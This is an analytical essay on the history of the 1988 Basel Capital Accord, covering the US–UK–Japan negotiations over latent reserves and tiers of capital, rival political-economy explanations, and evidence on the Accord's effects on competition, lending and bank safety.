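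In April 1987 the Basel Committee decided to work quickly towards a common standard based on the British and American text. The Japanese delegates objected because they thought it unrealistic to ignore their banks' latent reserves, the unrealised gains on shares that had long helped the banks absorb bad loans. The Americans and the British replied that share prices were too volatile to rely on, and British banks could not count such gains at home either. The Germans opposed any wider definition of capital. Japan was isolated, but it would not commit fully unless it won some concession on its latent reserves.

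In early June, Taylor led an American delegation to Japan. His hosts showed him the capital ratios of large American, British and Japanese banks, calculated roughly by the formula in the January agreement. The British ratios were very high, the American ones lower and the Japanese ones extremely low. They then compared the ratios with the banks' credit ratings. Moody's, an American rating agency, gave its highest grade to nine Japanese banks but to only one large American bank, J.P. Morgan. It rated BankAmerica ten grades lower. The Japanese officials asked whether a rule made sense if it ranked banks so differently from the market.

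However, the Japanese banks' high ratings may have reflected the expectation that the state would rescue a failing bank. Such ratings were not a sound basis for a rule meant to make banks bear their own losses.

The Americans nevertheless dropped their outright opposition and hinted that part of the gains could count. Tamura thinks the argument about ratings helped, but also that the United States needed the agreement to include Japan, which had most of the world's largest banks. Later in June, at a Committee meeting in Brussels, Japan said for the first time that it could accept the plan in principle. The members also agreed on a two-tier definition of capital, with latent reserves in the second tier.

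They still had to settle the percentage. The rapid rise in share prices made this easier because it increased the banks' gains and made the banks more confident that they could meet a strict standard. In August the bankers' federation gave up its demand for 70% and announced, "We can't accept zero, but we are flexible." On 13 September 1987 officials from the three countries met in London and agreed on 45%.

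The 55% discount seems to have come from Japanese tax rates. By Tamura's account, a Japanese bank that sold its shares paid 50% to 60% of the gain in tax, and the negotiators settled on the middle of that range. The Basel Committee also cited the danger of falling share prices as a reason for the discount, but the tax alone can account for all of it. The discount therefore left little or no margin for a fall in prices, even though the risk of such a fall had been the main American and British objection in April.

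A second limit mattered too. Latent reserves belonged to tier 2, and tier 2 could not exceed tier 1. For a bank with tier 1 capital of *T*, latent gains of *G* and no other tier 2 capital, the capital ratio is

$$\frac{T+\min(T,\;0.45\,G)}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}$$

Suppose that a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100, tier 1 capital of 4 and latent gains of 10. It can count 45% of the gains, or 4.5, but the limit on tier 2 reduces this to 4. Its total capital is 8, so its ratio is 8% and it just meets the Accord's minimum. If share prices fall and the gains halve to 5, it can count only 2.25, and the ratio drops to 6.25%. This puts the bank in breach even though it has made no bad loans.

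The following table shows the same bank with different latent gains, and the ratio it would have had if Japan had got the 70% it wanted.

| Latent gains | Tier 2 capital at 45% | Capital ratio at 45% | Capital ratio at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 (9 before the limit) | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 4 (4.5 before the limit) | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 2.25 | 6.25% | 7.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 4% | 4% |

To get back to 8% after its gains have halved, the bank has to raise 1.75 of new capital or cut its risk-weighted assets by almost 22%. Both are difficult when share prices are falling, because investors are less willing to buy new shares in a bank and its borrowers may be in trouble too. Japanese banks faced this problem after the Tokyo market collapsed in 1990.

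For a bank with large enough latent gains, however, counting 45% of them provided as much capital as counting the 70% that Japan had asked for. Suppose a bank had tier 1 capital of 900 billion yen and latent gains of 4 trillion. It could count at most 900 billion yen as tier 2, and 45% of its gains would be 1.8 trillion, twice that limit. Its gains would have to fall by more than half before the choice of percentage affected its capital ratio. If the big Japanese banks had gains on this scale, that would help explain why they gave up the higher figure so readily.

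A bank in this position needed more tier 1 capital, and the booming stock market let it raise some cheaply. Each new yen of tier 1 allowed it to count another yen of the gains it already had, so a share issue added twice its own value to total capital. The Ministry of Finance, which knew more about the negotiations than the banks did, encouraged them to issue shares and kept warning them that the final terms might be severe. The banks started raising large sums in April 1987 and raised about 10 trillion yen over three years, but their assets grew about as fast as their capital until 1989.

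Japan also had a problem with banks that owned each other's shares. Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank owned 3.4% of the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan, which in turn owned 2.7% of Dai-Ichi Kangyo. If two banks sell each other new shares worth 10, both report 10 more capital, although neither has received money from outside. France and Britain therefore made banks subtract their investments in other banks from their own capital. But American banks had also bought stakes in other banks, because they expected Congress to relax the limits on banking across state lines. The Committee let each government decide whether to require the deduction, and ruled out only mutual holdings "designed artificially to inflate the capital position" of the banks. In April 1988 Japan's Ministry of Finance proposed to deduct mutual holdings only when banks had arranged them for that purpose.

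Japan had less success with collateral. Japanese banks always asked even the soundest companies for security, so Japan's negotiators argued that a secured loan should need less capital than an unsecured one. Tamura considers the final rules a partial success for Japan, but the Accord gave Japan little of what it had asked for. A loan to a company got a lower weight only if it was secured by cash or by securities issued by the governments of industrial countries or certain development banks. Home mortgages had a weight of 50%, but a loan secured on a company's factory or land had a weight of 100%, the same as an unsecured loan.

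### The other nine members

The other nine countries on the Committee were unhappy with the bargain that three members had struck in London. Markus Lusser, the vice-president of the Swiss National Bank, warned that "the willingness to co-operate internationally could suffer damage in the long run". Blom's claim that the process had so far excluded the smaller members is a little too strong, since the whole Committee had met in April and June and had accepted the two tiers in Brussels. But the Americans and the British had written the text the Committee worked from, and the hardest question, how to treat latent reserves, was taken up in London.

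The others could still change the details. Most of their remaining disputes were over the definition of capital, because each government wanted to include whatever its own banks had plenty of. French banks had built up large reserves against loan losses after the debt crisis, so France wanted these to count as capital. Germany wanted a stricter definition and was probably the unnamed member that objected to the second tier in the Accord.

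France got only part of what it wanted. A general reserve held against losses that nobody has yet identified can absorb an unexpected loss, much as capital does. But if the reserve covers loans that have already gone bad, the money isn't available for other losses. The Committee allowed general reserves into tier 2 and gave itself until the end of 1990 to agree on how to distinguish these two kinds of reserve. If it failed, reserves that might include money for bad loans could eventually count for no more than 1.25% of risk-weighted assets, or temporarily 2% in exceptional cases.

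The Basel Committee published its proposal in December 1987, and six months of consultation changed little. Banks in most countries were fairly quiet because, according to Blom, they wrongly expected to get what they wanted when their own governments put the rules into effect.

One of the larger changes reduced the capital banks needed to lend to each other across borders. In the December draft, a loan of more than a year to a foreign bank had a weight of 100%, so a loan of 100 required capital of 8. The final text lowered the weight to 20% for borrowing banks in OECD countries, which reduced the required capital to 1.6. Blom credits France with this change, but the Basel Committee said in its note of 11 July 1988 that the banking associations of all the member countries had asked for some such distinction between groups of countries.

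The United States also obtained a concession that tier 1 would include a kind of preferred share on which a bank can skip a dividend without having to make it up later. A footnote in the December draft had defined the share capital in tier 1 as "excluding preferred stock", so it is hard to believe the Committee's description of the change, in its July note, as merely making explicit what had been implicit.

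The consultation did not change the 8% minimum. Tamura dates this figure to the final stage of the negotiations, but ten of the twelve countries had already supported it in the December draft. Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, who chaired the Committee, later said that the members had set it "by the seat of the pants". The figure was about what the better-capitalized banks already had. The Japanese negotiators had expected a figure between 7% and 9% and did not object.

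## Competition or safety: explanations of the Accord

Scholars agree on most of these events but not on why they happened. Some think bank supervisors solved a shared problem, while others think American politicians solved their own problem at the expense of Japanese banks. If the supervisors acted together for safety, a similar agreement elsewhere might need little more than a shared danger. If the Americans forced the rule on their rivals, such an agreement would also need a powerful country with a grievance and an important market it could close to others.

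### A dilemma that supervisors shared

Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, gave an early account of the agreement, based partly on telephone interviews with Federal Reserve officials in January and February 1988. Like Lichtenstein, he saw a conflict between governments' desire for safe banks and their desire for their own banks to win business from foreign ones. Governments had often relaxed their rules to give their banks a cost advantage, which he calls "competitive deregulation". If every government does this, the advantages cancel out and every bank is less safe.

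A common minimum is a way out of this dilemma, because each government can then require more capital without handicapping its own banks. Kapstein gives three reasons why governments managed to agree on one in 1987: changes in the markets had made national rules largely ineffective for global banks, supervisors had acquired a shared understanding of the risks ("consensual knowledge"), and the United States and Britain took the lead. He wrote about the subject again in *Supervising International Banks* (1991) and in a book, *Governing the Global Economy* (1994). According to *The ‘ebb and flow’ of transatlantic regulatory cooperation in banking*, scholars commonly treat the dilemma as the main reason why American and European officials cooperate.

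If Kapstein is right, supervisors would have worried about capital before the Americans made an issue of it, and they would have thought about it in similar ways. Both seem to be true. Blom describes tentative talks among supervisors in which capital was already a concern, citing *Banking on Basel* (2008) by Daniel Tarullo, later a Federal Reserve governor. Most countries did not turn this concern into formal requirements, but supervisors began asking banks for their capital ratios. After the debt crisis they concluded that the existing rules had let banks take new risks without enough protection, not that banks had evaded supervision.

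But these talks did not produce a common rule. Charles Goodhart had special access to the Committee's archives and interviewed many of the people involved for his history of its early years, *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* (2011). He reports that in one early discussion of capital, the Committee described how its members treated debts that rank behind other creditors' claims, but did not try to decide which treatment was best or suggest a common one. The later scheme with six tiers of capital was just as undemanding. Their shared concern led the supervisors to meet and develop a common vocabulary, but after about ten years they had still not agreed on a minimum level of capital.

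The Basel Committee's own history puts more weight on safety. It says that the debt crisis heightened members' fears about falling capital ratios and that they "resolved to halt the erosion of capital standards". If so, their resolve can't have been very strong in March 1984, when Volcker's proposal drew little interest. Kapstein's interviewees also worked for an institution that had led the negotiations, and had some reason to describe the outcome as a shared success. Kapstein himself was later more guarded. *Architects of stability?*, his 2006 assessment of supervisors' cooperation, calls their achievements undeniable and "even unexpected", but their work unfinished.

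### A cost moved abroad

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, begin their explanation with American politicians, who in 1983 faced voters who resented the IMF's money as a rescue of the big banks and bankers who objected to stricter rules. An international rule could satisfy both groups by requiring American banks and their foreign rivals to hold more capital. Part of the cost would then fall on people who could not vote in American elections.

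Oatley and Nabors conclude that the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that the Accord offered no joint gains. They call this redistributive cooperation, meaning an international agreement that benefits some parties and harms others, who accept it because refusing would harm them more. In their account, a government would sign an agreement that made its own banks worse off because the United States had used its financial market to remove the option of carrying on as before.

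Suppose Japanese banks earn 10 from international business under their own lax rules and would earn 7 under a common rule. Japan would refuse the common rule if its banks could keep the 10. But if the United States threatens to close New York to them, and they would earn only 4 without it, Japan has to choose between 7 and 4, so it signs. If American banks gain 2 from the agreement, the two countries' banks together are worse off by 1, although both governments agreed to it freely in the formal sense.

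In *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, an article for the Cato Institute's magazine, Oatley goes further and argues that safety did not require an international rule. Any government can make its own banks hold as much capital as it likes. Governments may have to agree on who supervises and insures a bank with offices in several countries, but they can do that without adopting the same capital ratio. In his view, the common ratio existed primarily because banks worried about foreign competition.

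Oatley is right that no supervisor needs foreign permission to raise capital requirements, but a common rule could still offer more than a transfer. A failing bank can damage banks abroad that have lent to it, and as Tamura points out, a government acting alone cannot deal with that risk adequately. Similarly, one of Blom's interviewees said that banks themselves wanted the banks they dealt with to be sound. Even without such spillover, if two governments both want stricter rules but neither will go first for fear of losing business, both gain by moving together.

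Much depends on whether the Japanese government wanted its banks to have more capital, and on whose gains one counts. A rule that lowers the profits of Japanese banks might still benefit Japanese taxpayers, who would otherwise have to pay for a rescue. Both accounts of the Accord could be right, since Oatley and Nabors describe a transfer of income between two groups of banks, whereas Kapstein is mainly interested in the safety of the whole system.

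### A regulator with no acceptable rule

David Singer, also a political scientist, asks why some regulators campaign for common international rules while others resist them. *Capital Rules* (2004) treats a regulator as the agent of a legislature, which can intervene if it is unhappy with the regulator. The legislature can become unhappy when banks get into trouble and voters blame the regulator for being too lax, or when banks lose business to foreign competitors and complain that the regulator is too strict.

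In simplified form, a regulator has to choose a capital requirement *s* such that

$$m\leq s\leq h(f)$$

where *m* is the lowest requirement that legislators will tolerate after hearing from voters, and *h* is the highest one that they will tolerate after hearing from the banks. The upper limit depends on *f*, the requirement that foreign rivals face, because banks complain less about a strict rule if their rivals have one too. Suppose that *m* is ordinarily 4% and *h* is 6%. The regulator can choose 5% and nobody will interfere. Then a debt crisis raises *m* to 7%, while competition from thinly capitalized foreign banks lowers *h* to 5%. No requirement is now acceptable to both sides. But if the foreign banks also had to meet 8%, American bankers might put up with as much as 8%, and the regulator could choose anything from 7% to 8%.

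Singer therefore expects regulators to seek a common rule when instability at home calls for stricter standards but foreign competition would put their own banks at a disadvantage if they acted alone. Regulators who face only one of these pressures should be less interested. Like Oatley and Nabors, Singer looks for the cause in domestic politics, but in his account regulators mainly want to escape the conflict between these pressures. They need their rivals' rules to become stricter, and they don't particularly care whether Japanese banks earn less as a result.

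Singer's *Regulating capital* (2007) also compares banking with securities and insurance. Regulators in those two industries did not converge on common rules, even though the securities industry also went through financial instability. Instability in an industry is evidently not enough to produce an international standard.

### What started the process

Singer's explanation fits the American side best. In 1983 Volcker felt pressure from the banks and argued against strict new requirements. When Congress imposed them anyway, he became the main advocate of an international agreement. The same thing happened in 1986, when bankers' protests against the risk-weighted standard led American regulators to seek a partner in London.

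Oatley gives Congress a larger part than it seems to have played. He writes that Congress made higher domestic capital requirements conditional on completing an international agreement, but the 1983 Act contained no such condition. The regulators created that link themselves four years later, when they held back their final rules. In a 1992 interview cited by Blom, an official also said that Congress had not been much involved in the negotiations. This evidence fits Singer's account better than one in which politicians planned the transfer from Japanese banks, though Congress had certainly created the problem that the regulators were trying to solve.

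Bankers first used foreign competition as an argument against stricter rules, so the competitive grievance did not start the process by itself. The easiest remedy for a bank worried about cheaper rivals is to have no new requirement of its own. American banks began to benefit from an international rule only once Congress had ruled that out. Goodhart, commenting on Kapstein's later paper in *Architects of Stability?*, asked whether the interests of large banks had driven the Accord. At this early stage they had not, at least in the United States, where the banks fought the requirement from which the Accord grew.

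The debt crisis therefore better explains why American banks had to have more capital, and competition better explains why foreign banks had to have it too. Congress wanted to avoid the appearance of a bailout as well as to make banks safer. The two motives were also connected. Blom, following Kapstein's later book, notes that Japan responded to the debt crisis by letting its banks deduct part of their loan losses from their taxes. American banks, which had suffered from the same bad loans, feared their Japanese competitors even more.

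### What brought the other countries in

Britain joined early, without being threatened. Its banks already had high capital ratios, so it had little to lose from a common standard. Banks on both sides of the Atlantic also encouraged the agreement. The Bank of England had its own regulatory reasons too, so redistribution at Japan's expense may have been one of several attractions for the British.

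Japan is the hardest case for the view that all the members gained. It objected, faced exclusion from New York and London, and then negotiated. This is largely what Oatley and Nabors would expect, but Tamura offers Japan as a counterexample to their theory. In his view, the Ministry of Finance wanted stronger banks but could not make them raise capital, so it used its negotiations with foreign governments to help it in its dealings with the banks. It could now say that the Americans insisted, an example of *gaiatsu*, the Japanese word for foreign pressure that officials can use for their own purposes at home.

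Another study of Japan's part in the Accord, by Hyoung-kyu Chey (2006), contradicts this. As Blom summarizes it, the ministry did not believe Japanese banks needed more capital. It had begun designing capital rules in the early 1980s because it feared friction with other countries. It let banks count 70% of their unrealized gains on shares as capital so that they could appear to comply without raising more, which Chey calls "cosmetic compliance".

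Choosing between these accounts is difficult. Tamura interviewed officials after the Japanese banking crisis of the 1990s, when people who had worked at the ministry might have preferred to remember being worried about capital. The ministry did push the banks to issue shares in 1987, but it might have done so only because it expected to lose the negotiations. Tamura reports that Japan fell short of the spirit of the Accord throughout the 1990s. He blames weak institutions as well as a lack of will, so this does not prove that the ministry had never wanted stronger banks. Even on his account, though, the ministry needed the foreign threat. Most likely, the threat brought Japan into the negotiations and some officials were content to take part.

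Most of the other members were European, and the European Community was already working on common capital standards with the same two aims of soundness and fair competition. According to Blom, a legal history by Joseph Norton (1995) treats this project as the main rationale for the Accord and the British and American agreement as an "intervening catalyst". Blom thinks this underrates the agreement, and seems to be right about the timing. The Committee had been reluctant to act while only the Community was working on standards, but decided to negotiate in January 1987, as soon as the Americans and the British announced their deal. Officials told interviewers in 1992 that the deal had been a strong incentive to overcome this reluctance. Governments that wanted exceptions for their own banks had to take part in writing the rule. Still, the European project shows that neither motive was unique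 to the United States.

Banks could also have reasons to adopt a foreign standard even if no one threatens them. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, argues that the United States and Britain dominate international capital markets, and that two things matter when they introduce a new rule: whether other countries have an incentive to copy it, and whether the dominant centres suffer if they don't. Where the incentive is strong, markets can spread a rule with little political pressure. This might explain why more than 100 countries, most of which had no part in the negotiations, eventually adopted the Accord. It explains less about Japan in 1987, when American authorities were holding up bank licences.

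### What decided the text

The shared knowledge Kapstein describes is most visible in the structure of the rule. Supervisors had discussed risk weights and tiers of capital for years. Without those discussions, two countries would have found it much harder to agree on a text within a few months, and ten others to accept its outline within a year. Competition alone would not have led to this formula, since a simple ratio of capital to assets could also have been the same for everyone.

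The definition of capital owes more to national interests. Japan got its banks' latent reserves into tier 2, as France did with part of its banks' loan-loss reserves, and the United States got preferred stock into tier 1. Safety can explain why the Committee limited most of these items, but not why each country's list of sound capital so closely resembled what was on its own banks' balance sheets.

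Japan's success in getting latent reserves counted as capital is a problem for the redistributive account. If the Americans mainly wanted to burden Japanese banks, they conceded a lot. A typical city bank had published capital of 3% of its total assets. If all of this counted as tier 1 and the bank's risk-weighted assets were 75% of its total assets, which is possible for a bank with plenty of government bonds and loans to other banks, it already had the 4% of tier 1 that the Accord required. Its unrealized gains on shares could easily supply the other 4%, so it could meet the full requirement for 1992 without raising any money.

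Oatley and Nabors could reply that Japan would not have signed without the concession, and that the rule still slowed Japanese banks down. This is partly right, because a bank exactly at the minimum has to find more capital before it can lend more to companies. But in 1987 a Japanese bank could sell shares at very high prices, so at first it could meet even this requirement cheaply. Blom also says in a footnote that off-the-record interviews from the 1990s contradict the claim that the Americans succeeded in pushing regulatory costs onto their competitors. The footnote gives no names or quotations, so nobody can check it, but the calculation also counts against the claim. The Americans may well have tried to shift costs to Japanese banks, but the text they accepted was poorly suited to this while share prices stayed high.

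The Committee's choice of 8% over a lower figure is weaker evidence of a concern for safety than it first appears. A government that wanted to burden thinly capitalized rivals would also have preferred the higher figure, because a minimum that Japanese banks already met would not have burdened them. The 8% figure suited both purposes because it was close to what the stronger banks had. Better evidence of a concern for safety is that tier 1 had to make up half of the total, and that the Committee refused several requests during the consultation to weaken the definition of capital. Even the Germans, who had no obvious wish to slow down Japanese banks in particular, wanted a stricter definition than the one they got.

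The countries that fared worst under the Accord had no part in negotiating it. Most governments outside the OECD did not get the low risk weight, so banks had to hold the full 8% in capital against foreign-currency loans to them. Blom suggests that these countries' absence made this less controversial. There was a good prudential reason to be careful with such loans after 1982, but the same weight applied to sound and unsound borrowers. The Accord gave banks a reason to prefer lending to rich countries.

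### Whether competition was the founding motive

Strict international standards for banks are rare, although complaints about lax foreign rules are common. Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, finds that regulators have struggled to raise safety standards together and that the Accord was "a major exception", though it became much weaker over time. Verdier looks at three groups: national regulators, the financial industry and the governments of powerful countries. Initiatives usually succeed when at least one group strongly supports them and the others don't obstruct them. Banks like common rules that make it easier to work across borders, but they resist rules that cost them money. Governments can sometimes overcome this resistance after a crisis.

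During a crisis in the 1980s, American banks had an unusual reason to drop some of their resistance to regulation. They already had to hold more capital, so an international rule would cost them little extra but would cost their competitors something. Their wish for equal treatment led them to support regulation for everybody, though reluctantly and only because Congress had acted first.

Competitive equality was therefore one of the Accord's founding motives, but not the only one. It best explains why an American rule became an international one, and it influenced many parts of the definition of capital. It doesn't explain why the Americans wanted a stricter rule, and the countries that joined later had other reasons, above all their banks' access to New York and London. But safety alone would probably not have been enough either. If Japanese banks had been as well capitalized as the British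 ones, Congress would still have demanded more capital after the debt crisis, but American bankers would have had much less to complain about, and Volcker might never have needed to take the matter to Basel.

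## Whether the Accord equalized competition and made banks safer

Wagster found in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* that news about the Accord raised the wealth of Japanese banks' shareholders by 31.63% and had no significant effect on shareholders of banks elsewhere. Japanese banks' share prices should have fallen as the terms emerged if the Accord was going to take an advantage away from them. Wagster concluded that they had kept their pricing advantage.

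### What investors made of the news

Wagster used an event study, a method that infers from share prices what investors think a piece of news is worth. It starts by estimating how a bank's shares usually move with the stock market. The abnormal return around an announcement is whatever that usual movement does not explain:

$$AR=R-(\alpha+\beta R_m)$$

Here *R* is the return on the bank's shares, *R*ₘ is the return on the whole market, and α and β describe the usual relationship between the two. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% on the day of an announcement and the bank's shares rise by 3%, the abnormal return is 1.8%. The sum of the abnormal returns for a series of announcements estimates their total effect.

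The Basel Committee asked a working group to review the evidence on the Accord after ten years. The resulting paper, *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), describes Wagster's study of 57 banks in seven countries. The study covered 18 announcements, from the British and American statement of 8 January 1987 to the signing of the Accord on 11 July 1988. At least one announcement had a significant effect on bank shares in every country, but the effects added up to a significant total only in Japan.

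Wagster and two colleagues had reached a different result five years earlier, using 12 announcements and 27 banks from four countries. They found that American, British and Canadian banks lost value and that the effect on Japanese banks was unclear. The later study deserves more weight because it has more data and a better statistical model, but the answer evidently depends on the method.

The rise in Japanese bank shares also has more than one possible explanation. According to Jackson and colleagues, Wagster thought that investors saw the Accord as confirming the Japanese banks' gains in market share and calming a hostile political climate. If so, the Accord could have raised both the banks' costs and their share prices. Suppose that a common rule reduces a bank's value by 5%, but investors had seen a 30% chance that foreign governments would exclude the bank from their markets, which would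 reduce its value by 40%. Removing that risk is worth 12%, so the shares rise by about 7%. The shareholders' gain is therefore weaker evidence about the banks' pricing advantage than Wagster's conclusion suggests.

It is better evidence against the idea that investors saw the Accord as a defeat for Japan. Quillin, who studied how Japan implemented the Accord, also writes that investors regarded it as a victory for Japanese banks. That is plausible given the concession on latent reserves.

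Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which in Tokyo soon proved badly wrong in many respects. Other news may also have moved Japanese bank shares on the same days. The method removes only the shares' usual response to the market, and 1987 and 1988 were unusual years for Japanese banks.

Wagster, Kolari and Cooper (1996), in *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord*, examined share prices to see whether governments had used their freedom over tier 2 to give their own banks an advantage. Announcements about national choices affected the value of banks, but taken together they did not systematically favour or harm any one country's banks.

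### What the rule left unequal

Hal Scott and Shinsaku Iwahara's *In Search of a Level Playing Field* (1995) compared how Japan and the United States applied the Accord and concluded that it had not significantly levelled competition between the two countries' banks. It attributed this to differences in state support for banks, in accounting and tax rules, and in how supervisors worked.

State support can give a bank an advantage over rivals with the same capital ratio, but a common minimum ratio can reduce that advantage. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance each year of losing 10% of its assets. If its capital is 3% of assets, a rescuer would have to cover losses of 7%, so the expected value of the rescue is 0.07% of assets per year. With capital of 8%, the expected value falls to 0.02%. Jackson and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and think common standards may have narrowed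 differences in the cost of equity in this way.

Differences in accounting and supervision can make the ratios misleading. Suppose a bank has 100 of corporate loans and 8 of capital, and borrowers will never repay 3 of the 100. If its supervisor makes it write off the 3 now, its capital falls to 5 and its ratio to about 5.2%. If the supervisor lets it delay the write-off, it reports 8% and keeps lending. Two banks in the same condition can therefore face very different pressure to raise capital. Tax rules also affect how much profit a bank can keep, and retaining profit is the cheapest way for many banks to build capital.

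Reported ratios did become more alike for a while. Jackson and colleagues give these figures for the Basel Committee's member countries, in percentages of risk-weighted assets:

| Year | Average capital ratio | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 11.9 |
| 1992 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| 1996 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

The gap in capital ratios between the highest and lowest countries shrank from 5.1 percentage points to 2.7 by 1992, when the 8% minimum took full effect, and then widened again to 4.6. The later widening is not necessarily a failure. Some banks wanted more capital because their trading partners preferred to deal with a strong bank, and they have no complaint about foreign rules. Banks may have a complaint if their supervisors required more than the minimum, as some did.

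The review found no persuasive evidence either way on whether the Accord had significantly levelled competition. It suggested that accounting and the cost of capital mattered more than capital requirements. Scott and Iwahara concluded more firmly that the Accord did not level competition, but they considered only two countries, and the Accord could still have removed part of the old advantage between them.

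### The Tokyo crash and lending in America

Japanese banks stopped expanding abroad soon after the Accord. William Niskanen, then chairman of the Cato Institute, wrote that the standard "conveniently restricted" their penetration of American and European markets. But the banks retreated only after Japanese share prices collapsed, though the Accord affected how they did so.

The Nikkei index of Japanese shares lost more than half its value between late 1989 and early 1992. The fall reduced Japanese banks' latent reserves and therefore their capital ratios. Peek and Rosengren (1996), in *The International Transmission of Financial Shocks*, report that the ratios of many major Japanese banks, including seven of the ten largest banks in the world, temporarily fell below 8%.

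Economists usually find it hard to tell whether a shortage of capital makes banks lend less, because banks tend to run short of capital in recessions, when companies also want to borrow less. Peek and Rosengren avoided much of this difficulty by studying Japanese banks' lending in the United States. A fall in Tokyo share prices weakened the banks' capital without directly changing how much American companies wanted to borrow.

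They followed the American branches of 29 Japanese banks at six-month intervals from September 1988 to September 1994, which gave them 315 observations. In simplified form, they estimated

$$\frac{\Delta L}{A}=a+bK+\text{other factors}$$

where Δ*L* is the change in the branches' loans over six months, *A* is their assets and *K* is the capital ratio of the parent bank, both measured at the start of the period. The other factors included American employment growth, Japanese companies' investment in the United States and the fall in Japanese land prices, which stood in for bad property loans that the banks had not yet admitted to.

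The estimate of *b* was 2.2, meaning that if the parent's capital ratio fell by one percentage point, its American branches' loan growth in each six-month period was lower by 2.2% of their assets. Loans made up about 60% of the branches' assets, so this amounts to roughly 7.5% of their loans per year. If a parent's ratio fell from 8% to 6.25%, as in the earlier example of a bank whose latent gains halved, its branches' lending would be about 13% lower after a year than otherwise.

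Several checks support this explanation. The result hardly changed when Peek and Rosengren measured the branches' lending relative to that of non-Japanese banks in the United States, so weak American demand is unlikely to be the cause. The parent's capital ratio also had no significant effect on lending by the Japanese banks' American subsidiaries. Unlike a branch, which is legally part of its parent and relies on the parent's capital, a subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital. The effect remained when lending by branches and subsidiaries was added together, so the banks had not simply moved loans from one to the other.

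Japanese banks reduced their overseas lending, while their domestic lending kept growing slowly. Peek and Rosengren think the banks valued their long relationships with Japanese companies more than newer ones abroad. The cuts overseas meant that a crash in Tokyo hurt American borrowers. The effect was potentially large, because Japanese banks had made 18% of all commercial and industrial loans to borrowers in the United States in 1990. American banks presumably welcomed the chance to win back business.

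Other studies found similar pressure inside Japan. Ito and Sasaki (2002), in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that between 1990 and 1993 banks with lower capital ratios tended to reduce lending and to issue more subordinated debt, which ranks behind other creditors and counts as tier 2. *The Effect of the Basel Accord on Bank Lending in Japan* compared international banks, which had to meet the 8% standard, with domestic ones, which had to meet a Japanese rule of 4%. After the Accord, lending became more sensitive to capital at the international banks but not at the domestic ones. This difference makes it harder to attribute the whole change in lending to Japan's weak economy. Some banks later moved from the 8% standard to the domestic rule.

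American bankers eventually got some relief from Japanese competition, but they owed it to the crash as much as to the rule.

The Cato Institute proposed dropping the common standard and making foreign-owned subsidiaries follow the rules of the country where they do business. That would have done little for American banks in the 1980s unless it also covered branches. Branches made about three quarters of the Japanese banks' American loans, by Peek and Rosengren's figures, and had no capital of their own for an American supervisor to regulate.

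### Japan's land revaluation law

By 1998 Japanese banks were reluctant to lend even to Japanese companies, and many people blamed the capital standard. On 31 March, the last day of the financial year, parliament passed a law that let banks revalue their land at current prices and count 45% of the gain as tier 2 capital. Land prices had fallen a long way, but much of the banks' land was still worth more than they had paid because they had bought it so long ago.

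The law let a bank revalue its land only once, within two years. If the land later lost value, the bank did not have to reduce its capital. Allen and Chakraborty (2007), in *Revisiting the Level Playing Field*, treat the law as a gift of regulatory capital that banks elsewhere did not receive. Banks gained this capital without earning it or raising new money from shareholders. All but one of the ten large banks they list used the law, and on average the revaluation was worth about 0.3% of the banks' assets.

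Under the Accord's 8% minimum capital requirement, a bank with extra capital equal to 0.3% of its assets could make new corporate loans equal to 3.75% of its assets, if it had enough tier 1 capital to match.

Allen and Chakraborty used quarterly data from 1983 to 2003 to examine what the banks did with the extra capital. They compared changes in lending before and after the law, allowing for economic growth, consumer confidence and lending by non-Japanese banks. The law had no significant effect on total lending in Japan, but banks with larger gains on land moved from home mortgages to company loans, which earned more but had twice the risk weight. In the United States, well-capitalized Japanese banks lent less, especially against property. Allen and Chakraborty think they moved some of this business home to finance Japanese manufacturers.

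The evidence for this chain of events is not strong. The Japanese data combine all banks of the same type, so the comparison covers only three groups. The effects of the law are dated from the start of 1999, so anything else that changed around then could account for part of the result. Two weeks before the law passed, the government announced a plan to restructure 21 major banks with public money, and several of the largest banks merged over the next few years.

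Still, a government could give its banks a regulatory advantage ten years after signing an agreement to prevent this. The effect on foreign competitors is less clear. If Allen and Chakraborty are right, Japanese banks competed less in the United States, although an American bank might have expected them to use the extra capital against it.

### Capital and safety after 1988

The simplest argument that the Accord made banks safer is that capital ratios rose. The average in the countries that wrote it went from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. But only 0.3 points of that rise came by 1992, while banks were preparing for the full requirement. The other 1.6 points came in the next four years, when the requirement did not change. The Accord explains the improvement among weak banks better than it explains the rise in the average. The lowest national average rose from 6.8% to 8.8% by 1992, and countries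 that had started near or below the minimum increased their ratios most.

Jackson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from more than 130 papers. At least at first, formal requirements seem to have led weakly capitalized banks to hold more capital than they would have otherwise. This effect is hard to separate from pressure by investors, who may have demanded more capital anyway. The Accord may also have helped investors apply that pressure by letting them compare banks in different countries by roughly the same measure.

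The Accord's defenders can also point out that around 100 countries had introduced the standard by 1999. Adoption alone does not make a bank safer, and a government can adopt a standard without enforcing it. But the rule evidently affected banks in some places. Allen and Chakraborty cite research by Chiuri and colleagues on 15 emerging economies, which found that banks reduced lending after the Accord's introduction, particularly in countries that enforced it strictly or were also having a financial crisis. Some of the loans they no longer made may have been unwise.

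The 8% minimum may have been too low for some banks. British and American supervisors apparently thought so, since they set higher requirements for individual banks. Japan's experience suggests that they were right to be cautious. One estimate that Peek and Rosengren cite put bad loans at about 7% of all Japanese bank loans in 1992. A bank with that share of bad loans would lose 3.5% of its lending if it recovered half their value. If it had only corporate loans and the minimum 4% of tier 1, the loss would use up almost all of its core capital. Falling share prices would also have shrunk its latent reserves.

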